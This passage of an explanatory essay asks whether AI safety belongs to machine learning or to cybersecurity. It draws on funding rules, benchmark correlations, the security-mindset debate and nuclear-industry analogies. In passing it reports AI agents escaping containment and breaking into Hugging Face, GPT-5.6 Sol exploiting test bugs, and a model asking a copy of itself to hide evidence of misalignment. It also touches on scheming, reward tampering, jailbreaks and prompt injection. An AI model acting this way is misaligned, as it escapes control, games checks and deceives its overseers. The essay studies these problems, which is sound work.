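| NSF's safety programme | No, because the research is about adversaries | Study accidental failures instead |
| DARPA's GARD | Yes, as an attack through manipulated inputs | Add images and sound or video, and stop inventing attacks |
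| NSF's cybersecurity programme | Yes, as an attack on an AI system | Little, as long as defence remains the main purpose |
| AI Forge | Yes, under adversarial robustness | Finish within a year and show a use in national security |

The hospital team's subject fits GARD's rules better than its plan does. DARPA required every team to work on still images and at least one of audio and video, and teams could study text only in addition to these. The hospital team could have studied chatbots that accept photographs, since an attacker can hide instructions in a picture. But DARPA allowed only published attacks, so the testers could not have invented their own. It also ruled out defences that only detected attacks, which would have excluded a simple filter for suspicious questions. DARPA wrote these rules in 2019, before companies had released chatbots like today's.

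NSF's cybersecurity programme is the best match. It prefers defences that hold up against strong attackers who change their methods, and the testers are there to check this. The sum is below the $1.2 million limit but above $600,000, so the team would also need a plan for collaboration and one for bringing more people into computing.

AI Forge has a challenge on defending interactive systems against attackers, including AI systems, that learn from each attempt. A civilian hospital is a weak example of national security, but a military hospital might be suitable. The team would also have to fit three years' work into one.

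The team could satisfy NSF's safety programme by removing the attackers from its proposal. It might instead study patients who are confused, in pain or writing in a second language, and whose honest questions sometimes get dangerous answers. The $900,000 proposal would fall into the programme's larger class of grants, which requires experiments on a real system.

If the team replaced "attacker" with "patient" to get the money, it would also need different evidence. The two projects could share a model, a laboratory and most of their staff, and some of the training might help against both problems. But instead of paying testers to break the chatbot, the team could collect a large sample of patients' real questions and estimate how often the chatbot gives a dangerous answer.

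## Is AI safety part of machine learning and data science?

The hospital chatbot team would spend most of its time training a model and measuring its errors, whichever programme funded the project. Machine-learning researchers and data scientists do the same work for other purposes, so some people regard AI safety as a speciality within these fields, like computer vision. Vision researchers have their own problems and conferences, but they use the general methods of machine learning, and colleagues from other specialities can judge their results. To belong to machine learning in this sense, AI safety would have to use the same methods and standards of evidence as the rest of the field, as well as study the same systems.

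### The case for inclusion

A bridge that collapses under ordinary traffic is a bad bridge, even if it was cheap and elegant. By the same reasoning, a dosing program that causes bleeding at midnight does not work, and its builders should have found the fault themselves.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, takes a similar view of the whole field. Critics had accused people who warn about AI of Luddism. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that this was like accusing nuclear engineers of Luddism for pointing out that a fission reaction needs control. He called the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective "simply bad engineering" and wrote that the AI community must take responsibility for the risks.

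This is a good argument about duty, but it does not settle who has the necessary knowledge. Architects, for example, must design buildings that people can escape from in a fire, but they still consult fire engineers. Russell also wants researchers to rebuild the foundations of AI, so the field he holds responsible for safety would be rather different from the machine learning universities now teach.

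Those who consider AI safety part of machine learning also worry that builders will neglect safety if it is somebody else's job. They point to cybersecurity, where programmers have often released insecure software and left specialists to patch the worst holes. The case of OpenAI's escaped agents gives this worry some support, because closing holes in the network did not change the training that had sometimes rewarded such behaviour.

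But separate specialists can also make things that builders would not produce alone. Few programmers could invent a secure message authentication code, but any programmer can use one that cryptographers designed. And a company can seat its safety researchers beside the people who train its models, whatever they studied. The worry is therefore a strong reason for the two groups to work together, but a weaker reason to treat their knowledge as a single field.

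### Harm as a loss function

There is also a mathematical argument for inclusion. Let h(f(x), y) be the harm that results when a model gives the output f(x) and the correct answer was y. If a safe model is one that does little harm on average, the safety researcher wants to minimise

E[h(f(x), y)]

This is the data scientist's expected loss, with harm as the loss function. In practice, people want a model that is useful and also keeps harm below some limit c, so they

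minimise E[ℓ(f(x), y)] subject to E[h(f(x), y)] ≤ c

A standard technique replaces the limit with a price λ for each unit of harm:

minimise E[ℓ(f(x), y) + λ h(f(x), y)]

Suppose the dosing program has three settings, with these results per 10,000 patients:

| Setting | Repeat blood tests | Serious bleeds | Total, if a bleed counts as 20 repeat tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low caution | 100 | 12 | 340 |
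| Medium caution | 160 | 5 | 260 |
| High caution | 300 | 2 | 340 |

A hospital that wanted as few repeat tests as possible, with no more than five bleeds, would choose medium caution. A hospital that set no limit but counted each bleed as equal to 20 repeat tests would make the same choice, as it would with any weight between about 9 and 47. Not every limit has an equivalent weight, but when one does, the safety requirement becomes another term in an average loss. A rule about disasters also fits this form, because if h is 1 when a disaster happens and 0 otherwise, E[h] is the probability of a disaster.

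If AI safety means low average harm on inputs as they naturally arrive, it is the ordinary modelling problem with a different penalty. This definition excludes attackers, and it is of little use for harms that nobody has thought of or that are too rare to appear in the data. Defending against attackers may still be a machine learning problem, though, since Mądry and colleagues trained their models to resist attacks in much the usual way.

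### What safety researchers publish

The claim that AI safety takes its methods from machine learning can be checked against the literature. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search ended on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by tracing works related to 11 influential ones, then screened the full set and kept 383.

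They sorted these papers into eight groups by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as how to train a classifier when some of the labels are wrong. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers, and the third with misspecified systems. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own reward, and included the few papers that argued directly about existential risk.

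The most common contribution was an algorithm tested on data. Many other papers trained simulated agents, and about 10 per cent offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments. A smaller number were purely philosophical, including some on whether an AI system could be a legal person.

This is good evidence that most peer-reviewed safety work up to 2023 used machine-learning methods, though the search probably overstates the share. "Robust" is a common word in statistics for methods that tolerate bad data, so it would bring in many papers on noise. The reviewers also left out work that applied to only one use, which would exclude many studies of a single car or medical device. They acknowledge that the review misses most preprints and the discussions on forums such as LessWrong. The search also ended less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, too early to include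 research on agents like OpenAI's.

The review gives less support to the idea that most people in AI safety come from machine learning. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recorded where authors worked, but their results do not show how many were machine-learning researchers.

They also draw a different conclusion from the same 383 papers, that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on making technology safe. They compare research on noisy data to reliability engineering, research on keeping agents within limits to control theory, and research on attacks to cybersecurity. They want people who doubt the predictions of extinction to feel that the field is theirs too, and the papers are broad enough to support that. The similarity to older safety work is less certain, because researchers in two fields can both care about reliability and use different methods. Safety engineers who complain that AI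 developers seldom begin with hazards evidently see a difference.

### What safety tests measure

If AI safety were nothing more than good machine learning, a more capable model would also be a safer one. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how far this is true of the tests that researchers use to measure safety. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, such as school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and put all the tests on the same scale.
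2. They found the weighted combination of the 12 scores along which the models differed most, a technique called principal component analysis. This one number captured about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score.
3. They gave the models a range of safety tests, arranged so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated the correlation between safety and capabilities.

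They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. Four of them are one place out, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and −1 exactly opposite ones.

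| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally relevant in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving the conversational answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as who gets a transplant | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite a jailbreak | −0.31 |
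| MACHIAVELLI | Doing less harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the 12 tests of ability correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. ETHICS therefore correlates with general ability more strongly than many tests of ability do. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests mostly reflected capabilities and the computing power used in training. A company could raise its scores on these tests by building a bigger model and then announce progress on safety, which is what the paper's title means.

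The results on images fit the mathematical argument well. One test used unaltered photographs that image-recognition programs find difficult, and its correlation with ordinary accuracy was 0.98. In another, an attacker's program altered the pictures step by step, as in the work of Mądry and colleagues, and the correlation was −0.42. On naturally difficult inputs, the safety problem and the modelling problem were almost the same. Against an attacker, better ordinary accuracy brought no protection. (The study drew these results from 63 models that developers had trained to resist attacks, so other models might give a different figure.)

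The choice of measure can also decide whether a safety property looks separate from ability. A well-calibrated program is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. For a program's confidence in its own answers, the score splits into two parts:

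Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

Here c is the program's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. The first part measures calibration, and the second shrinks as the program becomes more accurate.

Suppose program G always reports 85 per cent confidence and is right 95 per cent of the time. Its Brier score is 0.01 for calibration error plus 0.0475, or about 0.06. Program H reports 70 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time, so it scores 0 + 0.21. H is perfectly calibrated, but G gets the better (lower) score because it is more accurate. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and the calibration part alone.

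A high correlation does not prove that two tests measure the same thing. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. The 26 models had capabilities scores ranging from −7.56, for a very small model, to 4.85, and models that far apart will differ in nearly everything. Comparing models of similar ability would be a fairer check. A safety test may also correlate with capability because capability improves safety, since a model that knows which drugs interact dangerously will harm fewer patients. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties will improve as models become more capable, and advise safety researchers to work on others.

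The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so its exact correlations may not hold today. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were far more capable than any of those models, and most of the agents on the message board joined the attack even though they recognised it as unethical. This is only one incident, but it is consistent with the study's finding that more capable models were better at knowing what is right but did not behave better.

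Both sides of the argument over inclusion can use these findings. The tests whose scores rise with general ability support the view that ordinary machine learning will deal with much of AI safety. The others show that it will leave some of the work undone or make it harder. Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety, for machine-learning purposes, as a set of research goals that are measurably separate from general progress. That would make it a speciality within machine learning with its own aims, but an unstable one, because it would lose a subject each time ordinary progress solved a problem. They think this has already happened to some older tests of resistance to attack.

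### The case against inclusion

The opponents mainly argue that safety can conflict with performance and profit, so the people who build a system are badly placed to judge its safety. Russell gave some reason to doubt this conflict in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), where he said there was "a huge economic incentive to get it right". He expected people to stop buying robots if a household robot cooked the family cat because the fridge was empty.

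This works when the buyer suffers the harm and can see where it came from. Hugging Face was not buying anything from OpenAI when the agents broke in. Russell's own 2019 article also describes social media algorithms that learned to get more clicks by manipulating their users, a harm that came from successfully pursuing a commercial target.

Ren and colleagues also describe incentives to present ordinary improvements as safety work, since companies want to appear responsible and applicants want grants. Google DeepMind reported better results on one bias test as a safety gain, although the test largely measured ability (the correlation was 0.77) and its designers had included it only for comparison. Papers from well-known safety teams may also count as safety research because of who wrote them. The study doesn't establish how often any of this happens.

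A conflict of interest calls for an independent judge, but that judge can belong to the same profession. The outside auditors who check companies' accounts, for example, are accountants themselves. Machine-learning researchers are also used to balancing conflicting aims, such as accuracy, speed and cost. A conflict of interest is therefore a stronger argument for separate evaluators than for a separate field.

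Opponents also point to questions about systems that do not exist yet, such as machines more intelligent than people, for which data scientists have no records to learn from. Russell's main example in 2015 was whether anyone could prove that a system would never change the goals people had given it. He thought this would be fairly easy to prove for a program that learned to play Atari games, because it could act only inside the game, but harder for a robot that could reach the machine producing its score.

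Safety is even harder to prove for a system that rewrites its own code. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. So if a system could turn itself into any program, nobody could prove that every version would be safe. Russell suggested two ways to narrow the problem. Researchers could study which versions a system would actually reach, given its present code and experience. They could also borrow a method from air traffic control, where a proof assumes only that aeroplanes stay within cautious limits on acceleration, and so holds for any real aeroplane that does.

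These questions lie outside data science, but they may still belong to computing, because computer scientists have worked on proofs about programs since Turing. Researchers have also gathered data on some of these questions since 2015, and can now count how often a model schemes or hacks its reward in a test. This leaves the opponents with fewer questions that nobody can study by experiment.

Ren and colleagues distrust reasoning without data. They list plausible arguments on each side of several disputes and find that these predicted the measured correlations badly. For example, some people expect sufficiently intelligent systems to stop falling for attacks, while others expect attackers to improve just as fast. In the study, the answer depended on the type of attack. But a correlation across the models of 2024 is also a poor guide to systems that work differently. Russell replied to those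 who want to wait that if astronomers saw a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence.

Opponents also argue that machine learning alone cannot answer many safety questions. After the crash in Tempe, Uber needed to know how long a person can stay attentive while watching a machine that rarely fails, which is a question for psychologists. How much risk a hospital may impose on its patients is partly a legal and moral question. Sometimes the right answer is not to use a model at all, and training a model will not produce that conclusion.

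A field can depend on other subjects and still belong to its parent field, as medicine does with law and ethics. This dependence is a stronger reason to exclude AI safety in the broad sense than in the narrow one. *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"* (Ladkin, 2024) praises Russell as a commentator on safety in a broad sense, which covers all the social implications of AI, including military ones, and not just the functional safety of engineered systems. Hardly anyone would put all of that in a machine-learning department, but work on noisy data and calibration already fits there.

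### The quarrel over statistics and data science

Statisticians have had a similar argument about data science, and theirs has run for much longer. After Tukey's call in 1962 for a science of data analysis, others, including Cleveland, John Chambers and Leo Breiman, urged statisticians to widen their subject. Donoho (2017), in *50 Years of Data Science*, built on their work. A statistician at Stanford, he divided what he called "greater data science" into six activities:

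- gathering, preparing and exploring data
- representing and transforming data
- computing with data
- modelling data
- visualising and presenting data
- studying data science itself

Donoho's six headings for data science cover much more than traditional statistics courses, which concentrate on modelling. He wanted an academic field that would study how people learn from data and use evidence to improve their methods. He thought this field would enlarge statistics and machine learning better than the data science initiatives universities were then setting up. None of his headings includes the harm that may follow when somebody acts on an analysis, so even this broad version of data science has no obvious place for it.

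Peng (2017), in *Thoughts on David Donoho's "Fifty Years of Data Science"*, agreed that the time was right for another attempt to widen statistics, but argued that earlier attempts had partly failed. He believed the textbooks used in a typical statistics doctorate had changed little. Even if statisticians claimed all of data analysis as their field, their students would still learn mainly the old material.

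Data science later became an official degree subject in the United States and China without agreement on whether it was really statistics. The two countries' official lists of degree subjects classify it differently, but universities in both could still recruit students and award degrees in it.

The comparison with AI safety is imperfect, because statisticians and data scientists share the basic aim of learning from data, while safety researchers may want a model to do less, or want nobody to use it. But Peng's test, based on what students have to read, can be applied to both disputes. By that test, machine learning has only begun to include AI safety, which still has no area of its own in the main American computer science curriculum.

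## Is AI safety part of cybersecurity, or cybersecurity part of AI safety?

Security has its own area in that curriculum, and it also has accredited degrees and a large profession. Some security specialists consider AI safety a branch of their field, and some safety researchers consider protecting AI systems a branch of theirs.

### Five positions

*AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues* (Thacker, 2023) makes "AI security" the overarching term and lists AI alignment ("prevent AI from killing us") and AI safety beneath it. Thacker uses "AI safety" to mean only stopping a model from saying harmful things, such as how to make a bomb. He wanted clearer labels so that learners could find material and applicants could tell what a job involved, and he offered to revise his definitions if usage changed. The three new categories he proposes (for applications, models and software projects) all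 concern vulnerabilities and attacks, and he does not argue that security engineers know how to align a model.

The dosing program's large evening injection is a difficult case for this position. The patient bleeds, but nobody has read, changed or blocked anything without permission, so confidentiality, integrity and availability are all intact. Cybersecurity could cover this fault if it no longer required an attacker, but its specialists would then need to learn hazard analysis and how to run a clinical trial.

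*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks and colleagues, instead places parts of cybersecurity within AI safety. It divides safety into withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering machine-learning systems, and reducing hazards where those systems are used. Attacks on models come under the first heading, and using machine learning for cyberdefence comes under the last. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further and counts all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety, including work on misinformation and privacy. It calls for judging each effort on its merits rather than drawing arbitrary lines.

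Theft is a difficult case because a thief who copies the dosing program and never runs it harms no patient. The theft is a safety problem only if "harm" includes the owner's loss, and a definition that broad covers almost anything that can go wrong for anyone. Even then, AI safety would include only the security of AI systems, and most cybersecurity, such as protecting a hospital's payroll, has nothing to do with AI.

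Lin and colleagues divide the two by intent and want to keep them separate. They accept that a broad "AI safety" is useful in public debate, but they think researchers, funders and lawmakers now need more precise terms. Under their proposal, safety rules would require testing before release, and security rules would require cybersecurity standards and incident response plans. A lawyer who comments on European AI rules for a large company makes a similar case in *For Policy's Sake*, warning that blurring the terms can lead to misplaced legal requirements. For example, if a law required "safety testing" without defining it, one company might hire hackers and another might run a trial on patients.

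Qi and colleagues also treat safety and security as different aims, but they care less about the definitions than about making sure somebody pursues both. They call their framework a middle ground. Their position is close to that of Lin and colleagues, who also want an integrated approach to managing risk.

Cisco's joint framework puts this fourth position into practice. Chang and colleagues define safety and security separately, then catalogue them together because attackers combine them. An attacker might use one prompt injection both to get past a content filter and to steal training data. The technical part of the catalogue still leans towards security, the profession that wrote it, because it starts from what an attacker wants. It lists 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The evening injection has no obvious place in it, because that case involves no attacker and is not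 harmful content in the usual sense.

The fifth position, that the distinction matters little in practice, is easier to find among people who test and build systems. Trail of Bits' *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023) announced that the security firm would combine methods from both fields in one service. The service would assess a system's particular risks and then choose measures from either field. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) against sorting problems too rigidly into bias and content.

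The internet security specialist Eric Rescorla (2026) gives a technical reason for calling the usual line between safety and security "somewhat blurry" in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July. A user may unknowingly ask a chatbot for something its designers wanted it to refuse. Chatbots also refuse some innocent requests, so honest users have a reason to try again, much as someone attempting a jailbreak would. Rescorla reports that the best current practice for AI agents is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do, whether or not there is an attacker.

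This works well for containment, as with the fixed maximum dose, but less well for deciding how to test the system. Rescorla himself discusses safety and security in separate chapters and considers the risk higher when there is an attacker.

The positions would assign three of the hospital's possible problems as follows.

| Position | Evening injection causes bleeding | Visitor forges a blood test | Thief copies the model file |
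|---|---|---|---|
| Security contains safety | Security | Security | Security |
| Safety contains security | Safety | Safety | Safety, if the owner's loss counts as harm |
| Separate fields | Safety | Security | Security |
| Separate aims, managed together | Safety | Security for the forgery, safety for the injury | Security |
| Little practical difference | Whoever can limit the dose | Whoever can limit the dose | Whoever controls access to the file |

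### The security-mindset argument

Most of this disagreement is about names. A more substantial claim is that people who work on alignment should think like security engineers even when there is no human attacker.

Schneier called this way of thinking the "security mindset", the habit of looking at a system and asking how it could fail. His example was a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants by post. A friend was surprised that a company would post ants, but Schneier was more interested that it would send them to any address he wrote on the card.

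MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) applies the idea to advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote it as a fictional dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation. One character asks why security needs special skills, since all programmers try to prevent unexpected behaviour. The other replies with a calculation. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make it misbehave. The chance that a random input is one of these is

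10^100 / 10^2,400 = 1 / 10^2,300

Testing a billion random inputs a second would take about 10^2,291 seconds on average to find the first failure, far longer than the age of the universe, but someone who understands the program might find one in an afternoon. Yudkowsky argues that the opponent's malice matters less than the search, because any process that strongly selects for particular results can push a system into states its designers never imagined.

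He also distinguishes two levels of skill. A programmer with "ordinary paranoia" imagines a thief reading the password file, and so encrypts it and hides the key. But the computer can still recover the passwords, and a thief might make it do so. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a number that is easy to calculate from the password but very hard to reverse. The designer then no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file.

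Yudkowsky wants AI developers to remove assumptions in the same way. If an AI system can improve itself while its developers are asleep, they should make it stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for someone to check it, so that the design does not depend on a guess about how much it could improve overnight.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, from an online encyclopedia, expresses the difference between ordinary engineering and security in terms of logic. A bridge engineer needs to find one design that stays up. A security engineer needs to find one that survives every attack an opponent can think of:

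there is a design d such that, for every attack a, d withstands a

Arbital argues that a powerful AI creates a similar problem without being an enemy. If developers expect a system that maximises a score to choose the action they intended, they are claiming that

score(intended action) > score(o), for every other available option o

A single overlooked option makes this false. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber once suggested that a system rewarded for compressing its sensory data better would do science and create art. According to Arbital, though, such a system could score higher by making streams of encrypted zeros and then revealing the key. The data would look random at first, then shrink to almost nothing once the key was revealed.

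The argument has four premises:

1. The system, or the process that trains it, searches a large number of options effectively.
2. The score that guides the search is wrong in places, and some harmful options score higher than the intended ones.
3. Developers cannot find all these options by thinking of them one at a time.
4. A failure could be too damaging to put right afterwards.

The third premise has some support from ordinary software. In *Security Mindset*, a tester who examined one organisation's website every year describes how he kept reporting the same flaw in the same form, because the staff blocked only the inputs he had used and left the weakness in place. The fourth premise explains why the argument is mostly about very capable AI. Arbital compares the task with NASA's, since a space mission has no human opponent but often has to work the first time. Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security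 Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that the mindset matters most for new kinds of system, because their designers cannot look up established good practice.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has also linked alignment with security. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, which draws on his and Yudkowsky's writing, argues that making a system slightly easier to understand may make it more useful without making it more secure. In the hospital, a display that explained nine out of ten doses would help doctors, but the dose it didn't explain might be the harmful one.

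### Does training have an opponent?

Quintin Pope, who also works on alignment, objected in 2023 that ordinary training has no opponent. He argued that a defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work. But if a training method gives a model good values 99 per cent of the time, no attacker is searching for ways to make the method fail. Pope agreed that users try to jailbreak models after release, but said those attacks come from the users and not from the model.

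Pope also doubted that intuitions from computer security carry over to machine learning. A neural network often still works after engineers swap two neighbouring layers or double its size, whereas swapping two steps in a cryptographic procedure usually ruins it. This is a fair reason not to treat the two fields as the same kind of engineering, but it does not show that a model's good behaviour is equally hard to break. A network that tolerates swapped layers can still fail on an input chosen to make it fail.

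His better point was that nobody expects a good person to behave well under every possible input, because torture or starvation could make almost anyone act badly. A person or a model should be judged by whether they move towards such situations or away from them.

The usual reply accepts that training is not an enemy but points out that it is a search. Suppose the dosing program can choose among 10,000 schedules of injections. The score is right about 9,990 of them, and the best of these gets 95 points. The other ten cause bleeding at midnight but get 99 points because the patient's eight o'clock test is perfect. The program tries k schedules at random and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that it keeps a harmful one is

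1 − (1 − 10/10,000)^k

| Schedules tried | Chance of keeping a harmful one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Nobody in this example wants to hurt the patient. The score is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but a thorough search almost always finds the error. An accuracy of 99 per cent can therefore mean very different things, depending on whether it describes the finished model or the score used to train it.

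The example depends on the second premise, because more searching would make the program safer if the ten harmful schedules scored 50 points instead of 99. The example also assumes that training finds and keeps whatever scores highest. Pope doubted that training makes a model aim for a high score. He observed that a model trained to predict text does not seek out text that is easy to predict.

The danger may be greater when one model trains or checks another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) calls the first model the helper and the second the main system, and asks whether the main system would have the ability and the incentive to exploit the helper's mistakes. It rates the risk as high when the helper has learned to score answers the way people would, and low to medium when the main system only imitates examples. This suggests that the security mindset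 suits some training methods better than others, though the researchers describe their ratings as subjective.

Evidence from 2026 supports much of the reply to Pope. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's tests even though there was no attacker. OpenAI provided more direct evidence when it discovered that training had sometimes rewarded its research model for probing forbidden areas. This suggests that training can make a fault more common, much as an attacker returns to a method that worked. The intrusion at Hugging Face shows that the resulting agents can also attack other people's systems.

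The same evidence fits Pope's remedy, which was to avoid rewarding a model for bad actions. He did not claim this was easy, because developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly how they work. OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting broken tasks, a training change of the sort he recommended. Ordinary training has also reduced some bad behaviour. In OpenAI's work with Apollo Research, it lowered the measured rate of scheming, although a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

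None of these incidents involved a model that systematically worked to defeat its own training. The closest case comes only from OpenAI, which reported that a model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. So there is now good reason to use the security mindset when designing scores, tests and the environments meant to contain agents, but much less evidence for the stronger view that alignment will fail unless it can withstand every possible input.

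### Lessons from nuclear power

In nuclear power, safety and security have been separate for decades. Qi and colleagues describe separate negotiations and treaties for the two. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 covers the safe operation of power stations. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, covers theft and, since a later amendment, sabotage.

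Separating safety from security lets each field develop its own expertise, laws and ways of sharing information. Engineers at a nuclear plant can tell other countries why a valve failed without revealing where the guards stand. But the two groups may examine the same equipment for different reasons and get in each other's way. If a pump fails, the radiation is equally dangerous whether the cause is rust or sabotage. A locked door that delays a saboteur can also delay an engineer running to close a valve.

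In 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental organisation for nuclear cooperation, suggested that the two communities would benefit from working together more and sharing what they know. As Qi and colleagues report it, this advice concerns cooperation between two groups, so it supports managing separate aims together more than absorbing one field into the other. But it does not show how many accidents or attacks the separation caused, if any, or whether a single profession would have done better.

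The comparison between the nuclear industry and AI is weakest on sharing information. One of the main benefits of separating safety from security in the nuclear industry is that people can discuss accidents fairly openly. That benefit is smaller in AI because anyone with an account may be able to repeat a chatbot's reported failure, whereas a saboteur who cannot get into a nuclear plant can do little with a report about a rusty valve.

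Fixes for accidents and attacks also overlap more in AI. A power station can hire guards without redesigning the reactor, but protecting a model against either accidents or attacks often means retraining the same weights. Two teams that retrain the model without consulting each other could undo each other's work.

A reactor also doesn't look for ways out of its containment building. The nearest nuclear equivalent to OpenAI's escaped agents is an insider, an employee who misuses legitimate access. The comparison is imperfect because a power station hires its insiders, whereas an AI developer trains its agents and may have rewarded the behaviour it later has to guard against. If an AI company copied the nuclear arrangement, its alignment researchers and security team would need to talk much earlier than the nuclear industry's two groups needed to.

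### What each label may leave out

People who dislike the "security" label fear that institutions will neglect harms that have no attacker. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) accepted that a renaming can change only the name, but saw the British institute's renaming as a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus. Experts told Axios that a narrow approach might leave out ethical concerns such as bias in AI decisions. The British government has said that the institute would no longer focus on bias, so this concern is not just theoretical.

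However, the label did not fully determine what work was done. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that organises security testing, told Axios that some British safety work appeared to be continuing, including work to stop AI from generating images of child sexual abuse. Axios also reported that ethical hackers had already brought safety concerns into their security tests and were unlikely to stop. Sestito also worried that the "safety" label might lead the public to see safety work as censorship, as had happened in arguments over social media.

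The opposite fear is that "safety" rules will leave out attackers. Qi and colleagues describe how this could happen unintentionally. Academics could call for rules on "AI safety", assuming these will cover attacks, while officials who are used to treating safety and security as separate subjects write rules only about accidents. Both groups would think they had agreed, but the rules would not require developers to protect their models from attackers.

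This danger remains even under a broad definition of safety. Hendrycks and colleagues count attacks as a safety problem, but a company could adopt their definition and still employ nobody who knows how to carry one out. Qi and colleagues found that early tests of chatbots seldom used known attacks, which suggests that such gaps exist.

Leaving a problem out of one group's remit matters less if another group covers it. NSF's safety programme excluded attackers, but researchers could take that work to NSF's cybersecurity programme. A hospital with one small AI team may have no second group. Its managers need to say who will look for the midnight bleeding if they call the team "AI security", or who will check where the blood tests come from if they call it "AI safety".

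The term "AI security" can also become too narrow. Governments worried about foreign spies may use it mainly to mean protecting the leading companies' model files. Even if those files were safe from theft, a hospital could still use one of the models in an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in an email.
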